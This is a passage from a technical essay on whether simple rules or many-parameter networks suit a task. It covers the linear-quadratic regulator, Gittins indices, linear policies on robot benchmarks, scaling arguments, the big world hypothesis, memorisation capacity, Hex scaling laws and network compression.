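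To find the best correction, suppose that being at $x$ adds $px^2$ to the total cost from now on, for some constant $p$. The agent should then choose $u$ to minimise

$$x^2 + u^2 + p(x+u)^2.$$

The noise adds a fixed amount that doesn't depend on $u$, so it can be left out. Setting the derivative to zero gives $u = -\frac{p}{1+p}x$. With this correction, the expression equals $\left(1 + \frac{p}{1+p}\right)x^2$, which has to match the $px^2$ we started with. This gives the *Riccati equation* for the problem, $p^2 = p + 1$. Its positive solution is $p \approx 1.618$, so the best correction is

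$$u = -0.618x.$$

To see that nothing can beat this rule, rewrite the expression as

$$x^2 + u^2 + p(x+u)^2 = px^2 + 2.618\,(u + 0.618x)^2.$$

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when $u = -0.618x$, so any other correction adds cost. This holds however the agent chooses $u$, so even a network with a billion parameters and a perfect memory of the past could at best match this linear rule. If the noise has a variance of 1, the best rule has an average cost of 1.618 per step, compared with 1.67 for correcting half of the error each time and 2 for correcting all of it.

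With several measurements and several possible actions, the single number becomes a table with one entry for each pairing of a measurement with an action, so ten measurements and three actions need 30 numbers. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the general formula and defends the problem as a realistic starting point, because many machines respond almost linearly within their normal range and engineers can choose a cost function that is easy to work with. But it also notes that engineers put enormous effort into making machines respond this way, which is part of why the theory fits.

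### A limit, an obstacle and a delay

Small changes to the problem break different steps of the proof. Suppose first that the correction has to stay between −1 and 1. At $x = 5$, the rule gives a correction of −3.09, which is now impossible. The minimisation step fails because it relies on $u$ being free to take any value. The future cost is no longer $px^2$ either, since the system needs several steps to return from far away. Without noise, the best rule is still simple. It is $-0.618x$ when that lies within the limits, and the nearest limit otherwise. With symmetric noise, the best correction is a little stronger even near the target, because a random push could carry the system to where the limit matters. The best rule is then a curve with no simple formula, though a short table of numbers could approximate it.

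An obstacle is harder to handle. Suppose $x$ is the position of a walking robot, and the floor has a hole between 1 and 2 that the robot can step over but not into. From $x = 4$, the linear rule would take it to 1.53, inside the hole. The proof relied on the cost having a single lowest point, but the permitted positions now lie on both sides of the hole, and the robot has to compare the best position on each side. Without noise, the best step from 3.9 is −2.9, which clears the hole, while the best step from 4 is −2, which stops at its near edge, and no linear rule can switch between them this way. On an open floor with 20 obstacles, each passable on the left or right, there could be about a million routes to compare.

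A delay breaks the assumption that $x$ contains everything the agent needs to know. If corrections take effect one step late, the agent also has to allow for the correction already on its way. The best rule is then $-0.618$ times the sum of $x$ and the previous correction. This rule still has one adjustable number, but the agent must remember its previous correction. If the agent keeps using the original rule, a one-step delay makes the system swing around the target before it settles. With a two-step delay, the swings never die out, and with a three-step delay they grow.

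If the agent doesn't know the length of the delay, it has to learn it from experience, and the best correction depends partly on how much the agent would learn by making it. According to the big world hypothesis, agents in rich environments always face some ignorance of this kind. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar problem when the agent has to estimate how the system responds. An estimate from limited data can make a slightly unstable system look stable, and a rule based on that estimate may fail to control it. One method that allows for such errors guarantees a limit on how far its performance falls short of optimal. This limit shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

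### The Gittins index

In a bandit problem, a gambler chooses among several slot machines with unknown payouts. Playing the machine that looks best earns more now, but trying another might reveal a better one. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1.

A gambler who plans for every combination of what they might know about ten machines, with 100 possible states of knowledge about each, must consider 10²⁰ combinations. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) explains how Gittins avoided this by splitting the problem into a much smaller one for each machine. The gambler calculates an index for each machine from its own history and plays the machine with the highest index. In this example, that takes at most 1,000 index values.

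The index is the best ratio of discounted reward to discounted time that the gambler can get from the machine:

$$\text{index} = \max_{\tau}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t<\tau}\gamma^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t<\tau}\gamma^t\right]}.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\tau$ is a rule for when to stop playing. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) explains the index through a choice between a machine and a sure payoff, in which the gambler should play the machine whenever its index is higher than the payoff.

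For example, suppose a machine either always pays 1 or never pays, with equal probability, and $\gamma = 0.9$. One try shows which kind it is, and the gambler stops if it doesn't pay. On average, the discounted reward is 5 and the discounted time is 5.5, so the index is 0.91. The machine pays 0.5 per try on average, but trying it is better than taking a guaranteed 0.9 at every step, because the gambler can switch to the guaranteed payment after one failure.

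The proof requires the machines to be independent. If two machines share a hidden setting, a win on one suggests that the other is better than expected too, and an index based only on each machine's own history ignores this. The proof also requires that the gambler play one machine at a time and that the others not change while idle. According to the tutorial *The Gittins Index* (2025), the index is only approximately optimal if the gambler has to play several machines at once. For machines that change while idle, a generalisation called the Whittle index works well under certain conditions.

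### Deciding by the single best cue

Some even simpler rules ignore most of the available information. Suppose someone is judging which of two houses will be the better investment, using yes-or-no cues such as whether there is a garden. A linear rule gives each cue a weight and adds up the weights for each house. A single-cue rule goes through the cues from heaviest to lightest and decides by the first one that differs between the houses.

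Martignon and Hoffrage proved that the two rules always agree if every cue is yes-or-no and each weight is larger than the sum of all the lighter ones, as with 8, 4, 2 and 1. A house that wins on the cue worth 4 can't lose its lead, because the remaining cues add up to only 3. The proof doesn't apply to weights of 4, 3 and 2, because the two lighter cues together outweigh the heaviest. It also doesn't apply if cues can take many values, because a tiny advantage on the heaviest cue may count for less than a large disadvantage on another.

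Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, checked how often this condition holds in 51 real datasets from fields such as biology, economics and sport. With the numerical cues reduced to yes or no, an average of only 17% of the fitted linear rules had suitable weights, and in 32 datasets fewer than 1% did. But the single-cue rule still made the same choice as the linear rule for 96% of pairs in the median dataset. With the original numerical cues, the figure was 85%.

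The rules agree so often because many comparisons are easy. If one option is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one, any positive weights will favour it. Şimşek found this in about half the pairs with yes-or-no cues. In 87% of those pairs, one option met the weaker condition of never being behind in the running total of cues won, counting from the heaviest. That option wins under any weights that keep the cues in the same order.

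In the median dataset, the single-cue rule was 99.6% as accurate as the linear rule with yes-or-no cues and 96% as accurate with numerical ones. In the worst case, it was only 51% as accurate. The linear rule is a modest standard, since it chose correctly in 79% of pairs on average with numerical cues and 74% with yes-or-no cues, and a more complex rule might do better. The single-cue rule took its order of cues from the fitted linear rule, and Şimşek acknowledges that people may use a different order.

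### Linear policies on simulated robots

Simple rules can also do well on problems for which nobody has proven them optimal. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) tested linear rules on six popular benchmark tasks in which simulated robots learn to move. Each action was a weighted sum of the robot's measurements, with no neural network. The rule had 16 weights for the simplest robot, a swimmer, and about 6,400 for a humanoid.

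Their method changes all the weights slightly in a random direction, tries the robot with this change and with its opposite, and moves the weights towards whichever scored higher. It repeats this for many directions and averages the results. They added refinements, such as rescaling the measurements, without which the humanoid never learned. The best linear rule for the humanoid averaged 11,600 points, the highest score reported at the time.

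The table compares the linear rules with SAC, the deep-learning algorithm from the earlier discussion of humanoid mazes. Both had the same number of simulated time steps. The SAC scores are approximate because the researchers read them off published graphs.

| Robot | Time steps | Linear rule | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 million | 3,306 | 3,000 |
| Walker2d | 5 million | 4,205 | 3,500 |
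| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | 2,500 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | 11,500 |

The HalfCheetah result shows that the linear rules were not optimal on every task. The reported scores were also averages over only three runs with well-chosen settings. When Mania and colleagues repeated the training with 100 random seeds, about 70% of runs succeeded on most robots, but only 20% did on Walker2d.

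These results are evidence about the benchmark at least as much as about linear rules. Many researchers had considered the humanoid one of the hardest tasks of its kind, yet a robot could score nearly 5,000 points by standing still for 1,000 steps, because it earned 5 points for every step on which it hadn't fallen. Other researchers had counted 2,500 or 5,280 points as success. Mania and colleagues left out this bonus during training because their robots otherwise learned to stand still. Even then, some humanoids hopped on one leg or walked backwards. High scores on this benchmark were therefore poor evidence that walking needs a deep network, or even that the robot could walk properly.

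A failure can be equally hard to interpret. In *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020), linear rules trained by imitation did reasonably well on some of these robots, but were not competitive on the ant and the humanoid within a reasonable training time. Mania and colleagues had already found a high-scoring linear rule for the humanoid, so the poor result on the humanoid may have been due to the search rather than the simplicity of the rule.

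Mania and colleagues recommend the linear-quadratic regulator as a benchmark because its best possible cost is known. They tested a version with three measurements in which the learner didn't know how the system responds. Random search, a general method, found nearly optimal rules, but it needed orders of magnitude more data than a method designed for the problem's structure, which estimates the response and then solves the Riccati equation. The gap arose even though both methods produced linear rules.

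### Networks that learn the optimal strategy

A large network can learn a simple optimal method by itself. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, on ten prediction tasks and four bandit problems, each with two slot machines. Each game lasted 20 steps and used new payout settings, so the network had to learn a strategy for exploring rather than remember which machine was better.

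The trained networks earned almost exactly as much as an agent using the Gittins index. Strictly speaking, the index is optimal only for games without a fixed end, and these games had one. When each machine either pays or doesn't, the optimal agent needs to remember only four numbers, the wins and losses on each of the two machines. The networks for the bandit problems had roughly 600,000 parameters, but the extra capacity couldn't improve on the optimum.

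The researchers also compared the networks' memory with that of the optimal agents. They could usually translate a network's memory into the counts the optimal agent would hold, and those counts produced nearly the same behaviour. The reverse translation often failed. One likely reason is that the networks stored unnecessary details. An optimal agent treats heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as the same, because only the totals matter, but a network may store them differently. In the bandit problems, similarity between memories is also weak evidence, because it was often no greater after training than before.

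Mikulik and colleagues chose tasks with known optimal solutions. They note that their result depends on the network being able to represent the best strategy and on training finding it. Either condition may fail in more complex environments.

### How many training tasks it takes

Even when a simple method is optimal, a network may learn a different one if its training is too narrow. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) gave transformers problems, each with a hidden list of eight weights. The prompt contained up to 16 examples, each with eight random inputs and an output equal to their weighted sum plus noise. The network had to predict the output for new inputs.

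If the hidden weights can be any numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, the best possible method is *ridge regression*, which fits the examples but pulls the estimate slightly towards zero. With a single weight, the estimate is

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and the only adjustable number. If the inputs 1 and 2 came with the outputs 2 and 3, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.25, the estimate is 8/5.25, or 1.52. Without the pull towards zero, it would be 1.6.

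But the networks trained on a fixed number of tasks, each with its own list of weights. The method with the lowest loss on those tasks is to memorise all the lists and average them, giving more influence to those that fit the examples better. This fails on new tasks. For example, a network that had memorised only the weights 1 and −1 would settle on 1 when given examples with a true weight of 3.

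With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks behaved like the memorising method. With more tasks, their predictions gradually moved towards ridge regression, including on tasks they had never seen. The effect of further training changed more sharply. Training on more examples of each task moved the networks towards the memorising method below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and towards ridge regression above it. Raventós and colleagues infer that the change would become abrupt with unlimited examples per task, much as the majority-vote curve becomes a step with infinitely many voters.

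Above the threshold, the networks did better on new tasks because they failed to minimise their training loss. Memorising every training task would have lowered it further. When the researchers trained a smaller network four times as long, its threshold didn't move, which suggests that the failure wasn't caused by too little training.

Larger networks sometimes needed more varied training before they switched to the general method. The smaller network had about an eighth as many parameters, and its threshold was about an eighth as high, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. This suggests that networks switch when they can no longer memorise the tasks. But making the larger network wider didn't raise its threshold, so memory capacity can't be the whole explanation. Raventós and colleagues also found that the threshold roughly doubled each time they doubled the number of hidden weights, from 8 to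 16 and then to 32. This is slow growth compared with the number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities, which grows exponentially with the number of weights.

### The dispute over toy problems

Lampinen, in *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, cites this experiment as evidence that more varied experience can change the method a system learns. He warns that the best solution to a toy problem, simplified for study, may not be the best at scale. The risk is greatest when researchers design the problem around a theory they favour, which he calls "setting your own homework". Someone who thinks the mind works by logical inference will naturally test it with logic puzzles, and a logic program will do well on them. Its success doesn't show how people know when to apply strict logic, or whether they use it at all.

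Lampinen suggests that researchers separate the design of tests from the design of solutions, and keep one fixed while they change the other. He still considers toy problems a useful starting point and admits that he has often designed tests together with the algorithms he expected to solve them. His criticism applies fairly strongly to the regulator, because its linear response and squared costs are what make a linear rule optimal. It applies less to Şimşek's study, which used existing data from many fields.

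In a comment below the post, a researcher who studies human vision defends controlled experiments. Participants have a lifetime of varied experience, so a simple task tests which solution their brains have found without limiting what they have learned. If a change to an artificial image affects people but not a model of object recognition, the model probably recognises objects differently. The commenter adds that most experimenters want to understand specific mechanisms rather than model the whole visual system.

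Simple problems also make it easier to check what a model has learned. The forum post *the pea the mouse and the llm* compares them to the mice used in medical research, and stresses that the correct computation is known in advance. Knowing it helped Nanda and colleagues work out how a network adds numbers on a circle. The Transmitter's *Not playing around*, an opinion piece on neuroscience, reports that networks of one to four neurons can solve many standard laboratory tasks, such as choosing repeatedly between two levers. It questions the value of modelling human behaviour on similar tasks with Centaur, a language model with over 70 billion parameters. But it concedes that some phenomena appear only in larger networks, such as successive layers that represent edges, then shapes, then objects.

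The commenter's defence works best for people and models that have learned from wide experience before the experiment. It doesn't cover Lampinen's main concern, which is models built or trained only for the laboratory task. If a four-neuron network makes the same choices between two levers as a person, this shows that the task needs no more than four neurons. It is much weaker evidence about how the person chooses, because the person uses the same brain for everything else.

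## Why complex environments call for many parameters

Four neurons can handle a choice between two levers because a good strategy for choosing has a short description. In some environments, good behaviour has no short description, so an agent has to store or compute whatever it can't compress. Its performance should therefore keep rising as it gets more parameters. This argument doesn't establish how compressible real tasks are, or whether large networks need their parameters to hold a solution or only to find one.

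### What can't be compressed

Suppose an agent meets 1,000 situations, each with two possible actions, and a coin toss decides which action is right in each. No rule connects the answers, so a complete record takes 1,000 bits. An agent with room for 500 bits could memorise half the answers and guess the rest, which gives 75% correct on average. The theoretical limit for 500 bits is about 89%, which requires a code that spreads the errors over all the situations. But almost no set of answers fits without error into fewer than 1,000 bits. Performance therefore rises with capacity up to 1,000 bits, beyond which extra capacity does not help.

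Most tasks don't require storing every answer separately. There are a million ordered pairs of whole numbers below 1,000, and a table of their sums takes about 11 million bits. The method taught in schools needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a procedure for carrying. Because addition is so compressible, the failure of GPT-3's smaller versions at three-digit sums must have another cause. Perhaps learning the rest of their training text left too little capacity for arithmetic.

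A short program can also be useless if it takes too long to run. The rules of a board game fit on a page, and a program that tries every continuation would play perfectly, but on a large board it would not finish in any practical amount of time. A network that has to choose moves quickly needs patterns stored in its parameters instead of the search. These parameters save time, so an agent with more time can use fewer.

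Finally, stored information helps an agent only if it is useful again. The order of the cards in past games is incompressible, but remembering it doesn't help in the next game. Scale therefore doesn't help when the data are simple enough to learn completely, or when only noise is left. It keeps helping when the data contain many increasingly rare patterns that a network can still learn.

### The last fractions of a bit

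*The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020), an essay on GPT-3, argues that ordinary text is such a source. An untrained model needs 8 bits to predict each character. Learning how common the letters are brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist brings it to between 3 and 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense, while people need about 0.7 bits per character.

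The later gains look tiny, as in Arora and Goyal's example of the ambiguous "they". In a similar sentence from the essay, guessing between "he" and "she" adds less than 0.02 bits per character to a model's average loss. Mistaking whether a character in a story is still alive adds even less. But the model can remove such errors only by keeping track of people, causes and intentions, which is why Gwern writes that "the last bits are deepest". He compares this to human life, where nearly everyone handles everyday actions well and people differ mainly in rare decisions.

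The essay also explains why a network might stop memorising. A small table of sums takes up less room than a general method for adding, so a network with little data learns the table. With enough examples, the table would take up more room than the method, so the network learns the method instead. This predicts that the mechanism will change as data and size increase, much as in grokking.

Gwern himself points out a gap in this argument for size. A model with human-level loss would have to understand a great deal, but this doesn't show that training will reach that loss. It might take more text than exists, or the network might use its extra capacity to absorb more facts and surface patterns without learning to reason. The essay relies on GPT-3's results to answer these doubts. Those results show that scaling had worked so far, but they can't show that the remaining bits require more parameters,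 since better data or longer training also lower the loss.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) draws a related conclusion from 70 years of AI research, arguing that general methods that make use of more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge of the task. He attributes this mainly to the falling cost of computation. Researchers who assume that the amount of computation is fixed will want to add expert knowledge, which helps for a while and then holds progress back. *The Bitter Lesson* describes search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit, and calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex".

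That last claim is the incompressibility premise, which the essay asserts but does not measure. The essay's historical part supports a broader conclusion than the need for many parameters, because search uses more computation without adding parameters. For example, a chess program can become stronger by looking further ahead with the same evaluation rule.

People also apply the lesson beyond the evidence for it. The Transmitter's opinion piece *Accepting “the bitter lesson” and embracing the brain’s complexity* uses it to argue that neuroscientists should train large models on recordings from many species and tasks. The piece says there is no reason to think neural data would be an exception, but one problem it raises is whether enough data can be collected and shared.

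In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls large language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. They made it possible to use enormous amounts of computation, but they depend on a finite supply of human-written text. He adds that scalable methods can be elaborate, and that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict.

### The big world hypothesis

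*The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (Javed and Sutton, 2024) turned the idea into a claim about agents and their environments. According to Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, Javed had argued in a 2023 talk that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent then can't represent the best policy even with infinite data. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton says the world is so much larger than the agent because it contains many other agents.

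*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) similarly argues that an agent that is part of its environment is smaller than that environment, so it can't hold an accurate, detailed model of it. This is nearly true by definition, but it doesn't show that a small agent must do badly. A thermostat is much smaller than the world, yet it keeps a room warm. Size matters only if the details that the agent leaves out affect how well it does.

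Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, build that condition into a definition. They measure an agent's capacity $c$ as the amount of information its current state carries about everything it has observed. Its error is the average gap between its predictions and those it could make with the full history. An environment is *k-complex* if the lowest possible error behaves like

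$$\mathcal{L}(c) \propto \frac{1}{c^{k}}.$$

With $k = 1$, ten times the capacity always cuts the error to a tenth. In many classical statistical problems, by contrast, the error falls exponentially as capacity grows, so a modest amount of capacity removes nearly all of it. If we treat the number of parameters as capacity, the corrected Chinchilla formula suggests that web text behaves roughly like an environment with $k = 0.35$ over the range of sizes tested. Ten times the parameters would then cut the avoidable loss due to limited size by a factor of about 2.2.

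Kumar and colleagues use Rule 110, a system with simple rules, as their example of a big world. It is a row of black or white cells that changes step by step. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so a table with eight entries describes the whole system. Yet Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given enough cells. When Kumar and colleagues hid part of the row and trained networks to predict the visible part, deeper networks had lower error, roughly following a power law. A world with a short description may therefore still need a complex predictor when only part of it is visible.

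The proponents recommend that agents keep learning, not simply that they be bigger. Kumar and colleagues divide an agent's error into useful information it discards and useful new information it fails to take in. An agent with limited capacity does best if it keeps replacing what it knows with whatever matters now. In a talk, Javed likewise recommended algorithms that need little computation and never stop learning, and warned that methods which work well with more parameters than a problem needs can fail when the world is too big.

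Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, object that it is artificial to impose a limit on capacity from outside. They treat the agent as a small region of a world that can run any program, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows fixed rules. The agent's internal state is finite, so there are always behaviours it can't produce. They then propose a goal called *interactivity*:

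$$\text{interactivity} = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past}).$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, first without access to its past and then with it. An agent scores low if it always repeats the same action, because its future is simple, or if it acts at random, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's highest possible interactivity depends on its capacity, and that an agent pursuing an approximate version of interactivity does worse if it stops learning.

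This result depends largely on the choice of goal, because interactivity rewards complex behaviour for its own sake, while a goal such as keeping a room at a set temperature does not. In the experiment, capacity alone wasn't enough to sustain interactivity. Deep networks with only linear layers sustained it and improved with size, mostly when they got deeper. Networks with a standard nonlinear function between the layers can represent more, but their interactivity collapsed.

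### How many adjustable numbers a task needs

The theories leave the complexity of actual tasks to measurement. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, proposed a way to estimate it. Instead of adjusting all the parameters $\theta$ of a network, they adjusted a shorter list of numbers $z$ and set

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the random starting point and $P$ is a fixed random table that spreads each number in $z$ over all the parameters. They increased the length of $z$ until the network reached 90% of the performance it had with ordinary training. That length is the task's *intrinsic dimension* for the network.

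| Task | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 |
| Recognising handwritten digits, convolutional network | 290 |
| Making a simulated humanoid walk | 700 |
| Recognising handwritten digits, fully connected network | 750 |
| Recognising objects in small photographs, convolutional network | 2,900 |
| Playing the video game Pong from the screen image | 6,000 |
| Recognising objects in small photographs, fully connected network | 9,000 |

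The order broadly matches the idea that richer tasks need more adjustable numbers. Shuffling the labels on the digits, so that the network could only memorise them, raised the intrinsic dimension from 750 to about 190,000. Network size mattered much less. Across fully connected networks whose parameter counts differed 24-fold, the intrinsic dimension for digits varied by a factor of only 1.33.

These numbers are far smaller than the networks' parameter counts. The fully connected network for digits had about 199,000 parameters, and fewer than 1 in 250 would have been enough under this method. But the numbers don't include what the fixed parts of the network contribute. The convolutional network needs fewer adjustable numbers because its design already assumes that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears. The 90% standard also leaves out the last part of the performance, where rare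 cases matter most. No comparable measurement exists for a whole language model trained from scratch, the case in which people most often invoke incompressibility.

### Bits per parameter

Capacity is easier to measure for stored facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained language models on invented biographies, whose information content they could calculate exactly. Across a wide range of sizes, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

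In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to generalise, and estimated that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with twice as many digits raised this capacity only slightly, so most of the extra digits held no usable information.

Suppose a model has to recall a billion facts, each containing 50 bits of information, or a little more than three birth dates' worth. That makes 50 billion bits, which requires 25 billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter, or about 14 billion at 3.6. If the facts are completely unrelated, better reasoning would not reduce the number of parameters needed.

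The two experiments measured the capacity of particular kinds of network, though, and a different design might store more. A model that can search a database needs parameters to understand the question and use the answer, but not to store the billion facts. The storage argument therefore applies to what an agent must know without looking it up, and many deployed systems can look things up.

### Why rare cases are worth remembering

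Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, shows why it can be a mistake for a learner to ignore a case it has seen only once, even though that case could be an error. He assumes that the data consist of many kinds of case, such as breeds of dog photographed from different angles, and that a large share of the data comes from rare kinds. A kind that appears once among $n$ examples might be too rare ever to come up again, but it might also have a frequency near $1/n$, and there may be very many such kinds.

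For example, suppose that a million examples include 200,000 kinds seen exactly once and 60,000 kinds seen exactly twice. A standard statistical estimate, the Good–Turing formula, puts the combined frequency of the kinds seen once at

$$\frac{2 \times 60{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 12\%.$$

A learner that discards all 200,000 examples could lose up to 12 percentage points of accuracy on new cases. It can't tell in advance which ones are worth keeping, so it does best to memorise them all, including some errors.

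Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested this on image collections in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They identified examples that a network got right only if it had trained on them. Removing these examples from the training set reduced accuracy on new images more than removing the same number of randomly chosen examples.

This explains why extra capacity can still help after a network has learned every general rule. The explanation applies only if the rare kinds are common when taken together and have little to do with each other. If someone discovers a rule that covers thousands of them, the network needs to store only that rule. On a task with a few frequent kinds, memorising individual examples would mostly preserve noise.

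### Larger boards in Hex

Researchers can vary the complexity of a board game while keeping its rules fixed. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained many agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He used AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a network learns from games against itself and guides a search over possible moves. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on these boards, so Jones knew how far each agent was from perfect play.

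On every board size, the best agents for a given amount of training compute played no better than at random when that amount was too small. With more compute, their Elo rating rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase, until they reached perfect play. An agent with ten times its opponent's compute would therefore win about 95% of games, and one with twice the compute would win about two-thirds.

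Jones suggests a toy explanation for these odds. If each player tries a number of random strategies proportional to its compute, and the player who finds the best strategy wins, then a player with twice the compute wins exactly two-thirds of the time.

The curve had the same slope on every board but shifted to higher compute as the boards grew. Each additional row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so going from a 5×5 to a 9×9 board takes about 2,400 times as much. Agents also needed more compute to start beating random play on larger boards. An agent with a fixed budget could therefore play perfectly on a small board, moderately well on a medium one and very badly on a large one. Jones found that results from small boards predicted the curve for larger ones well, and that the predictions improved as he included more board sizes.

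This is the clearest case of a capability threshold that depends on the environment in a regular way. It also shows that the number of possible situations can be a misleading guide to the compute needed. A 5×5 board has at most about 10¹² arrangements of stones and empty cells, and a 9×9 board has at most about 4 × 10³⁸. From the smaller board to the larger, the compute needed grew by a factor of thousands, while the number of arrangements grew by a factor of more than 10²⁶. The networks evidently found regularities that hold across many positions.

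Hex is weaker evidence about parameters because Jones measured training compute, which also increases with longer training. More search during play could replace some of that compute. Each tenfold increase in training compute let an agent reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search, down to a minimum. A moderately sized network can also learn to play perfectly on a small board, so Hex has the same limit as other problems that an agent can solve completely.

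DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) varied the richness of the environment more directly, and found that the advantage of larger networks depended on having something complex to learn. Its agents learned new tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with changing terrain, objects and hidden rules. When the agent's transformer grew from about 6 million to 265 million parameters, the median score after 13 attempts at a task rose from roughly 0.77 to 0.95. But among agents trained only in a flat room, larger networks did worse than smaller ones. Larger networks also gained more from a pool of 25 billion training tasks than from one of 200 million.

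### Holding a solution and finding one

Gwern asks why we need to train large models when small ones exist that perform just as well. If the parameters mainly help training succeed, the size of a trained network is weak evidence of how complex its environment is.

Pruning gives some support to this view. Han and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, cut a trained image classifier from 61 million parameters to 6.7 million without losing accuracy, by removing the connections with the smallest weights and training the rest further. Frankle and Carbin (2019), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, showed that some pruned networks, often less than a fifth of the original size, could learn the task from the start if they kept their original starting weights. With new random weights, they did worse. A large network may succeed partly because it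 contains many possible small networks, a few of which happen to have good starting weights. Finding those few, however, required training the large network first.

In distillation, a small network learns to copy the probabilities that a large one assigns to every answer. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes a large network that made 67 errors on 10,000 handwritten digits. A network with about half the parameters made 146 errors when it learned from the labels and 74 when it learned from the large network. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of distillation, because only the large network had been trained with techniques to prevent overfitting. Still, the small network could clearly represent a much better solution than the one it learned from the labels.

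How far a network can be compressed depends on what it has learned. A rule for recognising digits has redundancy to remove, but a store of unrelated facts has much less. Allen-Zhu and Li found that reducing each parameter to 8 bits left the capacity for facts unchanged, while reducing it to 4 bits cut that capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter. However good its teacher, a distilled model must lose facts once it is too small to store them all.

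A theorem gives another reason why a small network may be unable to hold the solution. Any reasonable model with $n$ adjustable numbers can usually fit $n$ examples exactly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked what it takes to fit them smoothly, so that a tiny change to the input can't change the output much. For noisy labels and inputs with $d$ independent-seeming dimensions, they prove that a model with $p$ parameters must have a steepness of at least about

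$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

A smooth fit therefore needs about $nd$ parameters. For 60,000 images with 784 pixels each, this is 47 million. A rough fit needs only 60,000, but the function would have to be about 28 times as steep.

The theorem explains why networks much larger than the data seem to require can be useful. It applies to what a trained network can represent, regardless of the training method. But real images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, so the true requirement is lower. The theorem also assumes that the model fits the examples more closely than their noise justifies. A model that doesn't fit the noise can be smooth with fewer parameters. The requirement therefore comes from memorising the examples, which matters most in the long-tailed data that Feldman describes.

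### When larger networks made agents worse

A larger network does not always perform better in a complex environment. In reinforcement learning, researchers used small networks for years because larger ones brought no benefit or did harm. *SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same result for the SAC algorithm on three simulated humanoid tasks. A standard network performed worse as it was widened from 0.1 to 17 million parameters.

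The researchers then changed the architecture but kept the algorithm. Their network, SimBa, rescales each measurement by its running average and variation. It gives the input a direct linear path to the output, to which other layers add corrections, and it normalises the internal signals to keep their size steady. With this design, performance rose as the network grew over the same range of sizes. On a harder set of tasks with humanoids and dogs, adding only the direct path raised the average return by 50 points, adding only the signal normalisation raised it by 150, and making all the changes together raised it by 550.

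Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to *simplicity bias*, a tendency to learn smooth functions before intricate ones. They measure it in untrained networks by feeding in a grid of inputs and checking how rapidly the output varies. Designs with a stronger simplicity bias on this measure also scaled better. This is a correlation among a few designs, and the same components make training more stable in other ways, so smoothness may not be the cause. Two earlier designs with a weaker bias also improved with size.

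Either way, the standard network failed because it trained poorly, which isn't evidence that the tasks needed few parameters. SimBa's success doesn't prove that they need many, though, since linear rules did well on similar robots. Most of the benefit came from enlarging the critic, which rates actions, rather than the actor, which chooses them. An agent may need a large network to learn a behaviour that a much smaller one could carry out.

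### Simple rules when data are scarce

A complex environment may also provide too little information to estimate many parameters. In ordinary linear regression, estimating $P$ weights from $n$ examples adds a prediction error of about $P/n$ times the noise variance. Suppose ten economic measures explain 1% of the variation in monthly share returns. With ten years of data, estimating their weights adds an error of about 10/120, or 8%, of the noise variance, far more than the 1% improvement the measures could provide. With less than about 1,000 months of data, always predicting a fixed average is more accurate, even though the market is complex.

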